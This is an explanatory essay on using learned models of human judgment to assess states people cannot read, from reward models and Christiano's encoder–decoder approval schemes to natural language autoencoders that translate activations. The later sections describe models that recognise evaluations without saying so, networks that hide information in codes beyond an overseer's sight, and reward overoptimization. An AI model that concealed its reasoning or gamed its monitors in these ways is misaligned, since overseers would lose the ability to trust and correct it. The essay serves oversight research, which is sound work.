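# Using learned models of human judgment to label states no person can inspect

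## What is a learned judge, and when is a state beyond human reading?

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that predicts the verdict a person would give. For example, it can pick which of two answers a person would probably prefer, or grade an essay using a marking scheme. AI developers rely on learned judges because training and monitoring a modern system takes far more verdicts than people can supply. In most of this work, a person could have given the verdict, and the judge only saves time.

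Learned judges are harder to use when no person could have made the judgment directly. For example, the inside of a neural network is a mass of numbers, and an AI agent that works for months leaves a record longer than anyone will read. These are unreadable states, which need to be judged but which no person can assess directly, because they are too large or in a form people do not understand. The overseer is the person (perhaps with AI help) whose judgment should count. Because the overseer has no opinion about these states, researchers use models of human judgment to label them.

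People mostly use the labels to train another system. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn more of it. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. Researchers also use "policy" for the trained system as a whole. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but tasks such as answering a letter or clearing a table have no score, so somebody has to build a reward for them.

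### Scores from comparisons

A reward model is a learned judge that outputs a single score. It is usually trained on human comparisons, since people often find it easier to choose between two things than to score either one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or of a program playing an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs that contractors declined. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to give the clips scores that predicted the contractors' choices. The researchers trained the policy on those scores and showed the contractors new clips of its behavior.

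The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives item A the score r_A and item B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

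Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices as well as possible over many comparisons. If a person chose A, the penalty is −log P(A preferred to B), which is 0.31 in the example. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training lowers r_A and raises r_B. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

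For text, developers usually start from an existing language model. In the standard construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model processes a prompt and an answer, and a small extra layer converts its final internal state into one number. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected.

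The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. A reward model of this kind therefore ranks answers without showing whether the best of them is good enough. The formula also doesn't distinguish disagreement among raters from doubt within one rater. If 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the best-fitting scores are the same as for a single rater who is unsure and picks A six times in ten.

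### Judges that follow instructions, and stand-ins for particular people

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer instructs to grade something, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It needs no comparison data of its own. A well-known prompt from 2023, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, explain its reasoning briefly, and then name a winner or a tie. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Agreement on specialist work is uneven. It is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts mark whether answers to 101 professional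 tasks met each item of a rubric. The better judges reached a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) asked a vaguer question, which of two outputs was better overall, and one judge reached only 0.08 against the majority of three experts. A majority vote of three judges raised this to 0.30, with a wide margin of error on 100 samples. The difference in questions probably explains much of the gap between the two papers, since "does the answer mention the filing deadline?" leaves less room for taste than "which is better?".

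A simulated rater is a model that should answer as a particular person or group would. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) names AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for collecting and simulating human preference data, as an early example. A developer uses an LLM judge to assess whether an answer is good, but uses a simulated rater to predict what a particular nurse or group of voters would say about it. If the nurse tends to overrate confident answers, a faithful simulation of her does too, and correcting that habit would make the simulation worse.

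### Why replace the person at all?

There are three quite different reasons for putting a model in the person's place, and much of the literature runs them together.

Sometimes the only obstacle to human reading is the number of items. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a language model reviewed tens of millions of records of coding agents at work. That was too many for any staff to read, though anyone on the staff could have read a given short session. About a thousand records raised alerts of moderate severity, and people looked at suspicious cases.

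Here a person can always check a sample. Suppose a reviewer takes 400 records at random and agrees with the judge on 360 of them. The agreement rate for the whole pile is then between about 87% and 93%, with 95% confidence, whether the pile holds a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. Rare disasters are harder to find, because if one record in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none. The reviewer may also be wrong, as the moderate agreement between *PRBench*'s experts suggests. More reading, more reviewers and a closer look at doubtful cases all help, and the obstacle to doing them is money.

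Sometimes a single item is too long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so an agent's record of 100 million words would take over 800 working days. A thousand readers could divide the record, but they may miss harm that lies in a combination of actions, such as a password the agent copied in its second week and an innocent-looking upload in its ninth. Sampling parts of an item can also miss what matters. One invalid step ruins a proof of 10,000 steps, and a reader who checks 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Proofs in a formal language are an exception, because a small program can check every step and people need only make sure that the statement and its definitions mean what they think. Length is a matter of degree, and a person can still judge a novel even though it takes many hours. The problem becomes one of principle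 when no one could finish even one item, or hold enough of it in mind to judge the whole.

An item can also be in a form that people cannot interpret. The standard case is an activation, the list of numbers inside a neural network at one point in its computation. An activation may have only a few thousand numbers, which fit on a few sheets of paper, but a person could read them all and still not know what the network was planning. The same is true of latent reasoning, which a model carries out in activations without writing it as text, and of compressed memories that a system stores in its own code. More time does not help, and neither does sampling, because the person cannot label even one item in the sample.

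A state in an alien form can be translated into English, but the translation tends to be too long for a person to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a translation method that needs hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining one activation for every token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens. The translator is also a learned model. Anthropic acknowledges that the translator's explanations can be wrong, and that errors about a model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text the model is reading.

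There are fairly good grounds for trusting a learned judge of short, plentiful, readable items, but a good record on those items does not by itself justify trusting one in the other two cases. In practice the cases mix. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes and then a model-based reviewer before any human response, so one monitoring system contains learned checks both on things people can read and on things they cannot.

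### From saving time to replacing sight

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a reward model to save human time. A contractor could watch and understand every clip of the system's behavior, but a reinforcement learning system might need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to rate. With the reward model, they needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per experiment. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

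A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, proposed the technique as a general route to alignment, which it defined as the problem of creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The proposal assumes that a model can learn those intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. If the second assumption holds, people can train a system to do tasks they cannot do themselves, as long as they can recognize success.

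Leike and colleagues gave examples of outcomes that people struggle to evaluate without help, including machine code, a folded protein and "the internal activations of a neural network". They also included outcomes with delayed effects, such as a new gene in an ecosystem, where a person can read everything available but the effects haven't happened yet. They proposed giving the person assistants trained with reward models on easier tasks. For a system that writes fantasy novels, one assistant might summarize the plot and another check the grammar, so that the user could judge the book without reading all of it. As the scheme repeats on harder tasks, the user does less and less of the evaluation, and they left open whether mistakes would accumulate. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the general problem as a yes-or-no question whose true answer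 is unavailable, for instance whether an agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. He said developers can mostly pay people to answer such questions for now, but eventually they won't be able to.

### Approval all the way down

Paul Christiano came to the alien-form problem separately, through his work in the 2010s on what he called approval-directed agents. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely rates anything himself, so Arthur relies on predictions of his ratings, which makes the scheme an early design for a simulated rater. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* later explained the scheme's appeal by saying that such an agent would not lie to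 its supervisors, because they would not want it to.

Approval of outward actions is not enough. Hugh will rate some bad actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that searches for high ratings by any means may find those actions. Christiano proposed applying approval to the agent's internal steps as well. Arthur should perform a given calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and should never look for errors in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh would not approve of the search. Approval cannot govern every step, because working out whether Hugh approves of moving a number from one register to another itself requires moving numbers between registers. At some depth the machine just follows its program, but Christiano wanted approval "all the way down" to that point.

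That includes the agent's internal representations. Arbital's *Learning representations* gives the example of a network that writes captions for images. The network first forms an internal description of the scene, in numbers, and then uses it to predict how well a sentence fits. Ordinary training adjusts both stages together, based only on the quality of the final caption. An approval-directed system would need human feedback on the description itself. Christiano saw two obstacles to this: feedback is very expensive, and "the human has to understand the learned representation and the rationale for the representation".

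He thought the issue was most pressing for persistent state, the memory a system carries from one step to the next. One could exempt memory from approval and let the system store whatever earns good ratings later. He preferred not to make this exception, partly because other work raises the same issue. For example, a factory designer's preliminary plans are valuable only for what they lead to. He pointed to some precedents for judging a representation directly, such as hand-designed features, but admitted that training on the final result seemed close to essential for networks with a running memory. He later proposed pairing an encoder with a decoder, so that the overseer judges the decoded output instead of the code.

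A learned judge removes the first obstacle, as the 2017 experiments showed for video clips. The second remains, but it now affects how the score is checked rather than whether one can be produced. A model trained on Hugh's verdicts about things he understands can score a memory he does not understand, but he has no verdict of his own to compare with that score, so validating it requires some other kind of evidence. Errors can also grow. Training a policy on the scores favors whatever the judge overrates, and enough of this training leads to overoptimization, in which the score rises while real quality falls. A judge that labels data for its successor can also pass on its mistakes. Finally, the label's connection to human approval is indirect, because Hugh approved of certain readable things and a model generalized from them to label a list of numbers he has never seen and could not interpret.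 Even if that label is accurate, it may not clearly count as Hugh's approval.

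## How can people approve of a code they cannot read?

Christiano's scheme uses an encoder and a decoder to let Hugh judge a memory he cannot read. The encoder turns a readable object into a compact code, and the decoder turns the code back into something readable. Christiano started with a simple case, in which an AI system sees a photograph and has to store a compressed version for later.

The encoder E turns the photograph x into a code z = E(x), and the decoder D turns the code into a reconstruction x′ = D(z). The overseer may have no idea what z means, but can compare the two pictures and judge whether x′ is a good reconstruction of x. These judgments define a loss L(x, x′), which is low when the overseer is satisfied. Training adjusts E and D together to minimize L(x, D(E(x))), with a limit on the size of z so that the encoder can't simply copy the photograph. The encoder therefore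 has to leave something out, and training favors leaving out details that the overseer doesn't expect to need, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

A useful system also has to change the things it stores. Christiano's example is turning a winter scene into a summer one. The system needs a function f that makes this change to the code, and the overseer can teach it by demonstration or by evaluation. In a demonstration, the decoder shows the winter picture D(z), the overseer makes a summer version F(D(z)), and the encoder turns that into a code, E(F(D(z))), for f to imitate. In an evaluation, the system applies f to the code, the decoder shows the pictures before and after, and the overseer gives a rating L(D(z), D(f(z))) between 0 and 1. (Christiano reuses the letter L, but here a high value is good.) If the snow is gone but a house has disappeared too, the overseer can see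 that and give a low rating.

Christiano concluded that the overseer has "lost nothing", because they can give the same feedback they would give if they understood the codes. Rating one operation at a time provides that feedback straight away. Rating only the system's final output would be simpler, but an agent might use an observation months after making it, and nobody can wait for thousands of runs of that length.

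### Where a model takes over from the person

A person could judge any one pair of photographs, but training needs millions of these judgments. In Arbital's *Learning representations*, Christiano had already noted that existing methods avoid this problem by using simple proxies for human approval. Researchers have since built a better proxy for pictures. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 judgments at about three seconds each, or roughly 400 hours in total.

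Training an image encoder can take more verdicts than people could practically give. *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder and decoder for 200,000 steps in the first stage alone. If each step used 100 images, a person would have to give 20 million verdicts. At three seconds each, that would take about eight years of full-time work. A learned judge is faster. A person can also say that a reconstruction is poor, but only a neural network can supply the slope of the loss, meaning how much the score would change if each pixel changed a little. Training uses these slopes to adjust the encoder.

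Zhang and colleagues first trained a network directly on people's choices, but it generalized poorly to new kinds of distortion. They did better by starting from a network that had learned to classify images. They feed both pictures to this network, compare the activations layer by layer, and use the human data only to weight each part of the comparison. The resulting score, LPIPS, is a learned model of L(x, x′) and is now commonly used in training image encoders.

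Judging a winter-to-summer conversion requires a different model, because LPIPS measures similarity and a good summer picture should look quite unlike the winter one. For each kind of operation on codes, somebody would have to collect human judgments of that operation and train a model on them, or rely on a more general model to evaluate the results.

### Codes within codes

A code for a photograph decodes into another photograph, which anyone can understand at a glance. Codes for ideas are harder to understand because a system might use concepts that people don't have, and explaining one symbol of its code could take many paragraphs of English. For this case, Christiano proposes a hierarchy of codes in which each level is explained only in terms of the level below.

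The bottom level, S, consists of snippets of English that a person can read and understand in five seconds. A message consists of a head, which is one snippet, and a list of other messages that the head can refer to. The head might be "the bridge in [1] is safe if [2] is true", where [1] refers to a message describing the bridge and [2] to a message making a claim about its foundations, each with references of its own. The size of a message is one plus the sizes of all the messages it contains, and Christiano set a maximum of 1,000.

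Suppose Hugh has trained an agent, A, that works with snippets. He can deal with a message of 1,000 parts without reading it all, because many copies of A can each open one part and answer a question about it. Hugh and the copies of A then compare each message with its reconstruction, as a single person did for photographs. They use their verdicts to train an encoder that compresses a whole message into one symbol of a new code, S⁺, and a decoder that reconstructs the message from that symbol. They also train a more capable agent, A⁺, to work directly on S⁺. Next, Hugh and copies of A⁺ judge messages whose parts are symbols of S⁺, and train an encoder that compresses those messages into a third code, S⁺⁺. Hugh can repeat the process for as long as it keeps working.

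One symbol can therefore stand for a great deal of English:

| Rounds of compression | Snippets in one symbol, fully unpacked | Reading time at 5 seconds a snippet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 1,000 | 83 minutes |
| 2 | up to 1,000,000 | 1,389 hours, or 174 eight-hour days |
| 3 | up to 1,000,000,000 | 1.4 million hours, or about 690 years of full-time work |

After one round, a person can check one symbol in a morning. After two, checking one symbol takes most of a working year, and the reader would probably forget the beginning before reaching the end. After three, no one can do it. Training is already impractical for an unaided person after the first round, because judging one reconstruction means reading both the original and the copy. That takes nearly three hours, so 10,000 verdicts would take about 14 years of full-time work.

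The scheme requires Hugh to unpack a symbol by only one level, relying on A⁺ to understand what is there. He could follow a single branch to the bottom and read the 1,000 snippets at its end in 83 minutes, but after three rounds those snippets are only a millionth of the whole. His approval of the upper codes therefore depends on the helpers' competence and honesty, and the helpers may become less reliable as the steps repeat.

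### Does help make the overseer good enough?

Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting them delegate sub-questions to copies of an AI system. In an example from Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019), a system cannot answer on its own whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how solubility is measured, then how much of each substance dissolves in a liter of water. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

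The next step is to train the system to give the combined answer by itself, so that it can help with harder questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a version of this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A human expert, H, takes a question, asks several copies of the system in training, X, a series of sub-questions, and combines the replies into an answer. They call the expert working with these copies Amplify^H(X). At first X answers at random, so the expert can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, which lets the expert handle slightly harder questions, and so on.

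A second model, H′, takes the expert's place for most of this process. It learns from records of the expert's work to predict which sub-questions the expert would ask and how they would combine the replies. X then learns from the answers that H′ and X produce together. H′'s task is easier than X's, since H′ only has to learn how to split questions up and put the answers together. But H′ has to keep learning, because X's replies change during training and the expert may respond to them differently.

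The researchers used five toy problems with known answers. In one, the system is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where a given item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, the expert asks X where it goes after 10, then asks where an item in that new position goes after 10 more. The other problems were finding the shortest path through a network, tracing a point in a branching diagram to the label on its tree, working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, and adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern. H and H′ never had access to the whole problem at once and could only ask about small pieces of it, much as Hugh can open only one part of a message.

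X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed the expert's input only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

However, the expert was a hand-written algorithm that always split the problem up correctly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that using a person would have introduced complications, and that the company had not yet tried it. The researchers acknowledged that their results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn how they do it. The algorithm also got immediate, correct answers to basic questions about the data, such as where one shuffle sends an item, which an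 overseer of codes would not. Hugh's equivalent is to ask what a symbol of S⁺ means, and that answer comes from a learned decoder that may be wrong. The 2018 results are decent evidence that the training loop can work when the answers to basic questions are reliable, but they don't test whether it works on top of a learned code.

Some ideas may also be hard to split into parts. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano imagines a group of people trying to write a good textbook on general relativity. Each person works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. No one person has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group, which must still get each sentence right. He thought this sounded hard. A code that is efficient because it contains concepts people lack would put Hugh and his helpers in a similar position, at least until a helper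 has learned the concepts.

### Approving a body of knowledge too large to read

Christiano later applied the same tools to the background knowledge that a system picks up from data, in a proposal called learning the prior, or imitative generalization. It starts from the fact that a neural network can fit its training data perfectly and still learn the wrong rule. If every husky in a set of labeled dog photos is standing on snow, a network may learn that a dog on snow is a husky, and then fail on photos of huskies on grass. A person who had never heard of huskies would find that rule silly and guess that the word refers to the large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs.

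To use that human sense of what is plausible, the method searches for a written body of background claims, Z, that people find believable and that helps them explain the data. If D is the set of labeled examples, with x a photo and y its label, the method looks for the Z that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over all (x, y) in D.

Prior(Z) is how likely people think Z is to be true before they see the data. f(y | x, Z) models how likely people would think label y is for photo x if they assumed Z was true. People then use the selected Z to label a sample of the new photos, and an ordinary model learns from those labels to label the rest.

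People's sense of what is plausible can settle a tie between two rules, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose people give the wolf-like-dog rule a prior of 0.1 and the snow rule a prior of 0.0001. The first term then favors the wolf-like-dog rule by log(1,000), or about 6.9, so that rule wins if both predict the training labels equally well. If the snow rule instead gives the correct label a probability of 95% and the other rule only 90%, each photo moves the total toward the snow rule by log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.054, and the snow rule wins after 128 photos.

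For dog breeds, Z could be a few pages long, and people could read it and answer the questions themselves. But a few pages can't hold everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano suggested that Z might be a library of books or a text of trillions of words. Nobody could read that, so f and Prior would have to model what people would say with help from amplification, or from debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and quote short passages of Z to the person deciding. Nobody would write Z out in full, either, because another model would produce any part of it on request, perhaps using a hierarchy of codes like the one above. A learned model would then judge whether Z is plausible, even though the full text of Z would never have been written.

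It is unclear how a judge could do this well. The plausibility of a large set of claims depends on how they fit together, so a judge can't rate each claim separately and multiply the ratings. A judge may find it easier to say whether a small change makes Z more or less believable, but a series of such comparisons may not lead to a good Z. The later review *notes on learning the prior* treats how to represent these bodies of knowledge as the central issue. Christiano himself came to expect that a competitive Z would be about as large as the network's weights and might look a lot like them, which brings back the problem of reading a network.

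If people could use Z properly, the final model would only have to label photos from the same pool that people had sampled, so its average accuracy on the sample would be a fair estimate of its accuracy on the rest. But as with any random sample, the check would probably miss rare disasters.

### What the decoder leaves out

All of these schemes assume that an overseer loses nothing by judging the decoded version. The overseer judges only what the decoder shows, so this assumption can fail if the encoder drops something important or if the code contains something the decoder does not show.

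Image encoders provide good evidence on the first of these. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether small text and faces survive encoding and decoding. They kept only the words that an automatic text reader could read in the original pictures, so that later failures came mainly from the reconstruction. Encoders lost much of the small text and facial detail. In their published examples, standard similarity scores, including LPIPS, disagreed with people about which of two reconstructions was better.

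Yue and colleagues found that much of this loss was avoidable. With a widely used encoder called LlamaGen, the text reader could still read 15% of words after reconstruction, and less than 1% of the smallest ones. Their own encoder used the same number of symbols per image and the same vocabulary size, but they added a second learned judge that used a text-recognition network to compare only the regions with text. This raised the figures to 53% and 16%, while both encoders scored 0.69 on a standard measure of general image quality. Extra training on pictures with a lot of text may explain some of the improvement, but a code of that size clearly had room for more of the words. LPIPS averages its errors over the whole picture, so a ruined street sign barely affected the score.

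When the system works on the code, the overseer no longer has the original x and compares the decoded pictures D(z) and D(f(z)). If the encoder dropped a "road closed" sign, the sign appears in neither picture, so the summer scene looks perfect. A careful person comparing x with x′ would have noticed that the sign was missing. An overseer who approves the encoder today also has to guess which details will matter months later, when the system uses the memory.

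The opposite failure is that the code holds more than the overseer can see. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a pair of networks trained together to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. The networks restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that roof as solid gray. They had learned to store the details in the map as pixel variations too faint for people to see. Changing the map's pixels by about 3 levels out of 256 ruined the restored photograph, as did ordinary JPEG compression. Nobody had designed the networks to hide anything, but many photographs fit the same map, so the networks could restore the right one only if the map carried extra information.

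In Christiano's scheme, the equivalent would be a code with features that f uses and D never displays. He suggested training f jointly with the encoder and decoder to make codes convenient to work with, but this could encourage such hidden features, because joint training would favor storing anything that helps f. The risk is more direct for methods such as natural language autoencoders, where the readable text is itself the code and could carry a hidden signal, as the map did.

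The scheme has some defenses against omissions and hidden content. The encoder and decoder are trained together on the overseer's verdict, which rewards them for keeping and displaying whatever the overseer cares about. The size limit also discourages hidden content, which takes up space that could have improved the reconstruction. The maps had no such limit, and a full-color image has far more room than a simple map needs. But a tighter limit forces out real details as well as hidden content. A stronger overseer, with helpers who check the signs, faces and numbers separately, could catch many omissions, as the text-reading judge did for Yue and colleagues. That judge worked because the researchers already knew that text was going missing. If a code were full of unfamiliar concepts, the overseer would have to learn what to check from helpers trained in the same process.

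Christiano accepted that the encoder can't preserve everything in every message, and hoped that it would keep the most important details. He wrote that it was "completely unclear if this proposal is realistic" and that he had not discussed any of the practical difficulties. But he saw no inherent philosophical obstacle to using approval to train an agent that works in codes people cannot read.

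## How can a judge assess a network's internal state?

A judge can assess an activation in two ways. It can evaluate a model's English translation of the activation, or it can be trained to score the activation's numbers directly. Translations are easier to test because a person can read them and catch some of the mistakes.

### Translating an activation into English

Natural language autoencoders use an encoder and a decoder, as Christiano's scheme does, but the overseer can read different parts. Christiano's overseer could read the original and the reconstruction but not the code between them. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is English, so the overseer can read it, but the original and the reconstruction are both activations. The overseer therefore can't judge how good the reconstruction is, and its accuracy has to be calculated.

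Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a language model whose activations they want to explain and make two more copies of it. One copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder, and the researchers put the activation h in that spot, where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. The verbalizer then writes an explanation, z, of four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads z and produces its own guess at the activation, AR(z). Training tries to minimize the squared error

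L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ],

which adds up the squared differences between the numbers in h and the numbers in AR(z), and averages the total over many activations and explanations.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

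Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense and the reconstructor cannot recover an activation from text, so the researchers began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked which features of each a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning favors those that lead to the best reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

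Neither people nor a learned judge rates the explanations in the main stage. The explanations stay readable because of the warm start and a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the style it learned there. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The closest thing to a human standard in the process is a set of summaries that Claude wrote from the text, without access to the activations.

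### What the explanations get right

The researchers first checked whether explanations recover facts that an activation should contain. They ran five tests with known answers on autoencoders for three Claude models, and scores improved as the FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder. A language model that read only the original text would do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing autoencoders but can't show that one reveals anything new.

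They also looked for hidden codes like those the map-making networks had developed. If the verbalizer encoded information in its word choice or the order of its points, rewriting the explanation should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

Another test used edited explanations to change what the model did. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's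 activation at that point. About half the time, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", though sometimes with odd phrasing. This is decent evidence that the explanation described something the model was using. The more direct test of replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on the older Haiku 3.5.

The best support comes from a case where the explanations led to a discovery that anyone could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before the model used it, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such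 examples.

The explanations also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, an explanation might get the topic right but include a source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims repeated at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and checking anything important by another method.

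### Does the model think it is in a test?

Developers test models in staged scenarios before release, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Sometimes it mentions its suspicion in its written reasoning, but the lack of such a mention is only weak evidence that it suspects nothing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

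Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each one, and gave the explanations to an LLM judge. They counted a transcript as aware if the judge found signs of evaluation awareness in any of the 50 explanations. By this measure, Anthropic found awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It was under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

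Since nobody can look up what the model believed, the researchers made three changes that should have affected the belief:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab.
- They added a vector to the model's activations that pushed it toward or away from representing a test.

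Measured awareness moved in the expected direction each time, although some of the differences from the realistic prompts were within the noise.

Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the LLM judge on 97% of them. This shows that the judge interprets explanations much as the researchers do, but they could still have agreed that often if the verbalizer had made up every explanation. A flagged transcript means that the model believed it was in a test only if the explanation is also true of the activation and the activation represents a belief rather than something that tends to accompany tests.

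The figure doesn't give an error rate for whole transcripts either. A judge that wrongly flagged 3% of explanations at random would flag 78% of transcripts, because each transcript gives it 50 chances. The actual judge flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using a coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so its false alarms on ordinary material must be much rarer than 3%. The measure also misses cases. In a blackmail scenario, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand can easily miss the relevant sentence. The researchers advise using the measure for comparisons, not as an estimate of how often the model believes it is in a test.

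Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the three changes reveal some internal state that differs between evaluations and real use. They object that this state may not be a belief, because a state that registered benchmark formatting, or how artificial a prompt looked, would respond to the changes in the same way. This seems right about the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts. The objection is harder to apply to the added vector, because the researchers derived it from a prompt that told the model it was being tested, which makes formatting a less likely explanation. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so they may have put the idea of a test where the verbalizer would find it. In that case, the result would show that the verbalizer can report a planted idea,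 but not that the model has the belief without the added vector.

### Picking out an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld have a more general complaint about reconstruction. They imagine an explanation that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. In that case, removing the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would leave the reconstruction about as good. Training rewards words that move the guess closer to the activation, whether or not they are true.

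Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested something close to it on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned several competing explanations into activations, and the explanation whose activation was closest to the real one won. The correct explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the correct explanation, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 usable conversations, the margin of error includes 50%, the rate expected by chance.

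One false claim increased the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between the vectors, by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction score therefore penalized a harmless change of wording about thirty times as much as a falsehood.

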